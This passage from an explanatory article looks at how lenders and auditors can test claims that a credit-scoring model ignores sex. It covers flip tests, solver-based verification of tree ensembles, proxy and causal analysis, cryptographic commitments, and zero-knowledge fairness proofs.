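The same approach works for boosted trees. If no tree splits on sex, the score clearly doesn't depend on it. If some do, someone has to check whether their effects cancel out. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) turns each split into a yes-or-no variable, which sorts all possible records into a finite number of regions, each with a constant score. A solver can then look for two regions that differ only in the protected features but have different scores. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness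 in Tree Ensembles* (2025) translates the trees into a formula where each solution is one pair of records that the model treats unfairly.

Deciding whether any such pair exists is NP-hard, so the search can become impractically long as a model grows. According to Naik and colleagues, earlier tools have done this for reasonably large collections of trees. Their own program counts the affected regions, which is harder but shows an auditor how widespread the problem is. With limits of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per case, it solved 1,552 of 3,194 cases, which used models of 10 to 100 trees up to six splits deep. It solved fewer than half of the cases in which the model had more than about 400 distinct split tests.

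For most datasets, the program in those runs also ignored any region where changing the feature moved the score by 2 or less. If the score is in log odds, as is usual for boosted trees that predict a yes-or-no outcome, a change of 2 could raise an applicant's chance of repaying from 50 to 88 per cent. A lender that claims no output would change has to set that threshold to zero.

Instead of searching, an auditor can compile the model into a logical formula that makes the same decisions. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes how this works for simple neural networks whose units add up weighted yes-or-no inputs and output 1 if the total reaches a threshold. The blind scorecard is such a unit. Suppose the compiler checks employment, then debts, then housing. Applicants with 30 or 40 points after two checks both need a home to pass, so the compiler merges the two cases. The finished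 diagram has four checks instead of seven, and none of them involves sex.

To test whether decisions depend on sex, the auditor sets sex to each value in the formula and compares the results. On the sex-using scorecard the results differ, because only women need both a steady job and no debts. Darwiche reports that researchers have compiled networks with hundreds of inputs into such formulas. But the method needs units that output only 0 or 1, and most modern networks have units with graded outputs. Forests of decision trees are easy to turn into a formula, but the formula may lack the structure that makes questions about it quick to answer.

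A single decision tree is much easier to check. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) shows how to compute the complete reason for any decision efficiently from the tree. A lender could do this for every refusal and check whether sex appears in any sufficient reason. By the theorems described earlier, one such refusal would prove the tree biased.

Attempting a proof requires access to the model, while a flip test requires only permission to submit records. Neither can detect a proxy for sex, and both can miss fields derived from sex. In a flip test, the auditor has to change all such fields together. If the model reads titles, for example, changing "female" to "male" but leaving "Mrs" in place creates a contradictory record.

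### No other feature was a proxy for sex

The claim that sex was not used is almost always false if taken literally, because most features carry at least a little information about sex. A lender can support the more limited claim that its features predict sex only to a stated degree, and that each feature receives points because it predicts repayment.

To test whether its model uses proxies for sex, a lender needs to know applicants' sex. Regulation B generally bars American lenders from asking, except in certain self-tests of compliance and for home loans, where they must ask so that regulators can monitor them. A credit card lender may therefore be unable to run this test using its ordinary records.

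Many analysts guess sex from first names. Suppose the guesses are wrong for 10 per cent of each sex, and the blind scorecard approves 65.6 per cent of women and 74.4 per cent of men. The approval rate would be 0.9 × 65.6 + 0.1 × 74.4 = 66.5 per cent among people labelled as women, and 73.5 per cent among those labelled as men. The measured gap shrinks from 8.8 percentage points to 7. An analyst who knows the error rate can correct for this, but only if the errors are unrelated to creditworthiness. If names from some immigrant communities are harder to classify, and people in those communities are approved at different rates, the estimated gap could be too large or too small.

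Even with perfect data on sex, the usual regression can miss the effect of housing. For example, a lender might apply the blind scorecard to 100 women and 100 men who all have steady jobs and other debts.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Own a home | 40 | 60 |
| Approved | 40 | 60 |
| Approval rate among homeowners | 100% | 100% |
| Approval rate among tenants | 0% | 0% |

In a regression of approval on sex alone, being a woman lowers the chance of a loan by 20 percentage points. Adding housing reduces the effect of sex to zero, because homeowners of both sexes get loans and tenants of both sexes don't. The Apple Card analysis had this limitation. A lender should report the figures with and without housing.

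Whether housing is a proxy for sex depends on repayment, so it can't be determined from either figure. Suppose that 95 per cent of the men and 85 per cent of the women would repay, whether or not they own homes. The repayment rate would be 91 per cent among all homeowners and 89 per cent among all tenants, only because men make up a larger share of homeowners than of tenants. A model fitted without sex would give homeowners higher scores, but the earlier check, fitting a model to women alone, would show that owning a home made no difference to repayment. A lender can run this check only on people it accepted.

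### Sex had no causal effect by any route

A lender making this claim needs a causal model and reasons to believe these assumptions:

- Everyone agrees what the cause is, for example sex as employers and lenders perceived it.
- The causal graph includes every route from sex to the decision.
- No unrecorded factor distorts the comparison between women and men, for example by determining both who applies and who owns a home.
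- The data include comparable women and men, which they would not in the town where every man owns a home and no woman does.
- For a claim about Anna herself, some assumption links the housing she would have as a man to the housing she has now.

The scorecard itself settles only the last step, from features to score. The rest requires research on pay, mortgages and family life.

Since nobody can confirm all these assumptions, analysts should report how much their answer depends on them. Sensitivity analysis relaxes one assumption by degrees and recalculates the answer. Bounds complement this by giving the full range of answers that the remaining assumptions allow. Among the imaginary lender's applicants, men's rate of home ownership is 20 percentage points higher than women's. The earlier estimate of a 6-point effect on the blind scorecard assumed that sex caused this whole difference, but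 some of it might arise because the lender's advertising attracts women who rent.

| Part of the housing gap that comes from who applies | Average effect of sex through housing | Chance that Anna would own a home as a man |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 points | 33 to 100% |
| 5 percentage points | 4.5 points | 25 to 92% |
| 10 percentage points | 3 points | 17 to 83% |
| All 20 percentage points | 0 points | 0 to 67% |

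In the second row, 55 of every 100 female applicants would own homes if they were men. Forty already own homes, so between 15 and 55 of the 60 tenants would own homes as men, which gives Anna's range of 15/60 to 55/60.

The lender could claim that sex had no average effect only if advertising and similar factors explained the entire gap. Even then, some of these women might have gained a home if they had been men, while others might have lost theirs, so the last row doesn't rule out an effect on Anna. To support the literal claim for every applicant, the lender would have to show that sex changed nobody's employment, debts or housing in a way that affected the score, which no credit file could show. For the blind scorecard, the lender can prove that sex has no direct effect and report a range for any indirect effect.

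### Did the model that was examined make the decision?

This evidence does not help Anna if the lender shows the auditor one scorecard and uses another. The lender can address this suspicion by storing the inputs, model version, score, pass mark and any staff changes for every decision. An auditor can then rerun old applications and compare the results with the stored scores. Rerunning Anna's application alone would prove little, because both scorecards give her the same score. Rerunning Bea's would show which scorecard the lender used, because they score her differently.

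The lender could still rewrite its records before the auditor arrives. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. The lender combines its scorecard with a long random string, runs both through a standard function and publishes the resulting short code. Later it can reveal the scorecard and the string, and anyone can check that they produce the published code. In practice, the lender can't find a different scorecard that produces the same code. The random string stops competitors from working out the scorecard's weights by trying likely ones until the codes match.

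A commitment shows what the scorecard was on a certain date, but not that the lender used it to decide Anna's case. To confirm that, the auditor has to rerun her application through the committed scorecard or see a proof linking the decision to it. Applicants can also commit to their own records when they apply, so that the lender cannot alter the inputs afterwards.

### Proofs about a secret model

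Lenders rarely want to reveal their models. A zero-knowledge proof lets a lender prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Researchers have built several such systems since 2024, and they prove quite different things.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes the method closest to the flip test. For one applicant, the lender proves a distance within which her other features could change without altering the decision, whatever her protected attribute. Any distance above zero means that her own decision passes the flip test. Bea would get zero on the scorecard that uses sex. But Anna would get a positive distance on both scorecards, so she could not tell from the certificate whether hers gives 15 points for being a man.

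Other systems let a lender prove a statement about groups. *OATH* (Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) lets a lender prove that the difference in approval rates between two groups stays below a limit, both on test data and on real applications. Applicants commit to their records, and random checks catch a lender that switches models. Every application must state the protected attribute, which American lenders are mostly not allowed to ask for. More importantly, a small gap is not evidence that a lender ignored sex. A lender could meet a limit of five percentage points by adding points to women's scores, while the blind scorecard would exceed that limit.

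In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) proved a gap between white and nonwhite applicants in real American mortgage data. To stop a bank from choosing flattering cases, they suggest that it commit to its full file before public random numbers select the sample, but they have not yet built this part. Their system also lacks a separate commitment to the model's weights that an examiner could check. They acknowledge that a bank could instead run the test inside secure hardware, which is faster but requires trusting the manufacturer.

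*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the gap in approval rates from the model's weights and population statistics, without testing individual applicants. The method is very fast, but the limits are too loose to mean much on their own. For three logistic regressions on the German Credit data, they ranged from 8.8 to 11.7, although a gap between two approval rates can't exceed 1 and the actual gaps were 0.02 to 0.10. The limits are useful mainly for comparing similar models.

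A lender can also use the system in *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) to prove that it correctly calculated a LIME explanation from the same committed model that made the decision. This would stop a lender from explaining Anna's refusal with a more innocent-looking model, but not from training a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations.

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that a boosted-tree model was trained on a committed dataset. That could support the claim that sex was not an input, provided the lender also proved that the dataset contained neither sex nor anything derived from it. The second proof is essential because the proof of training works just as well with gender among the inputs. One of the paper's tests used the Taiwanese credit card data, whose 23 features include gender.

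| System | Model tested | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Neural networks with at most 10 hidden units | About 1.17 minutes and 43.5 KB per applicant on German Credit |
| OATH | Logistic regression; network with 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds per application at the time, then 0.005 or 9.7 seconds each in the audit |
| FairZK | Logistic regression; network with 47 million parameters | 3 to 6 milliseconds; 343 seconds |
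| ExpProof | Networks with two layers of 16 units; forests of 5 or 6 trees | For the networks, up to 1.5 minutes per explanation and 0.12 seconds to check it |
| ZKBoost | 100 boosted trees, five levels deep, on the Taiwanese data | 22 to 38 minutes and 61 GB of communication |
| ZK-SR117 | Logistic regression with four features | 32 proofs of under 4 seconds each, covering 32,768 applications |

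None of the six proves that changing sex would leave every applicant's result the same. A lender with a plain scorecard could prove this quite simply by committing separately to the weights for employment, debts, housing and sex, then revealing only the weight for sex, which should be zero. A further zero-knowledge proof could show that Anna's 30 points came from those committed weights. Boosted trees and large networks have no single weight for sex to reveal, so the lender would need to prove the solver's result in zero knowledge, which takes much more work.

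### Matching the claims to the evidence

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Who can produce it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex was not an input | Feature list, code, data lineage and a rerun without the sex column | The lender and its suppliers | Proxies, effects through housing, decisions by staff |
| Changing recorded sex would change no output | A proof for all inputs, or a flip test that limits the share of exceptions | Anyone with the model; for flip tests, anyone who can submit records | Proxies, and derived fields that the test left unchanged |
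| No other feature was a proxy | Tests of how well the features predict sex, and of whether each predicts repayment among women and men separately | Someone with data on both sex and repayment | Weak proxies, and applicants who never received loans |
| Sex had no causal effect by any route | A causal model with defended assumptions, sensitivity analysis and bounds | Researchers with data from outside the lender | Whether the assumptions hold, and what would have happened to one person |

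For each claim, the lender also needs records linking the model in question to the decision.

Suppose that Anna's lender used the blind scorecard, committed to it in advance and kept complete records. The evidence would support this statement:

> You scored 30 points and needed 60. You earned 30 for steady employment and none for debts or housing. We did not use your sex, or anything derived from it, to build our scorecard or calculate your score. Changing the sex on an application would not change anyone's score. We give 30 points for owning a home, and fewer women than men in this area own one. We do not know whether you would own a home if you were a man.

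It would not support this one:

> Your sex played no part in our decision. Our scorecard does not receive it, and an independent study found that we treat women and men alike when they have the same employment, debts and housing.

The second sentence of that statement could be true even if sex affected Anna's score, because the study held housing equal, and sex could have affected her score only through housing.
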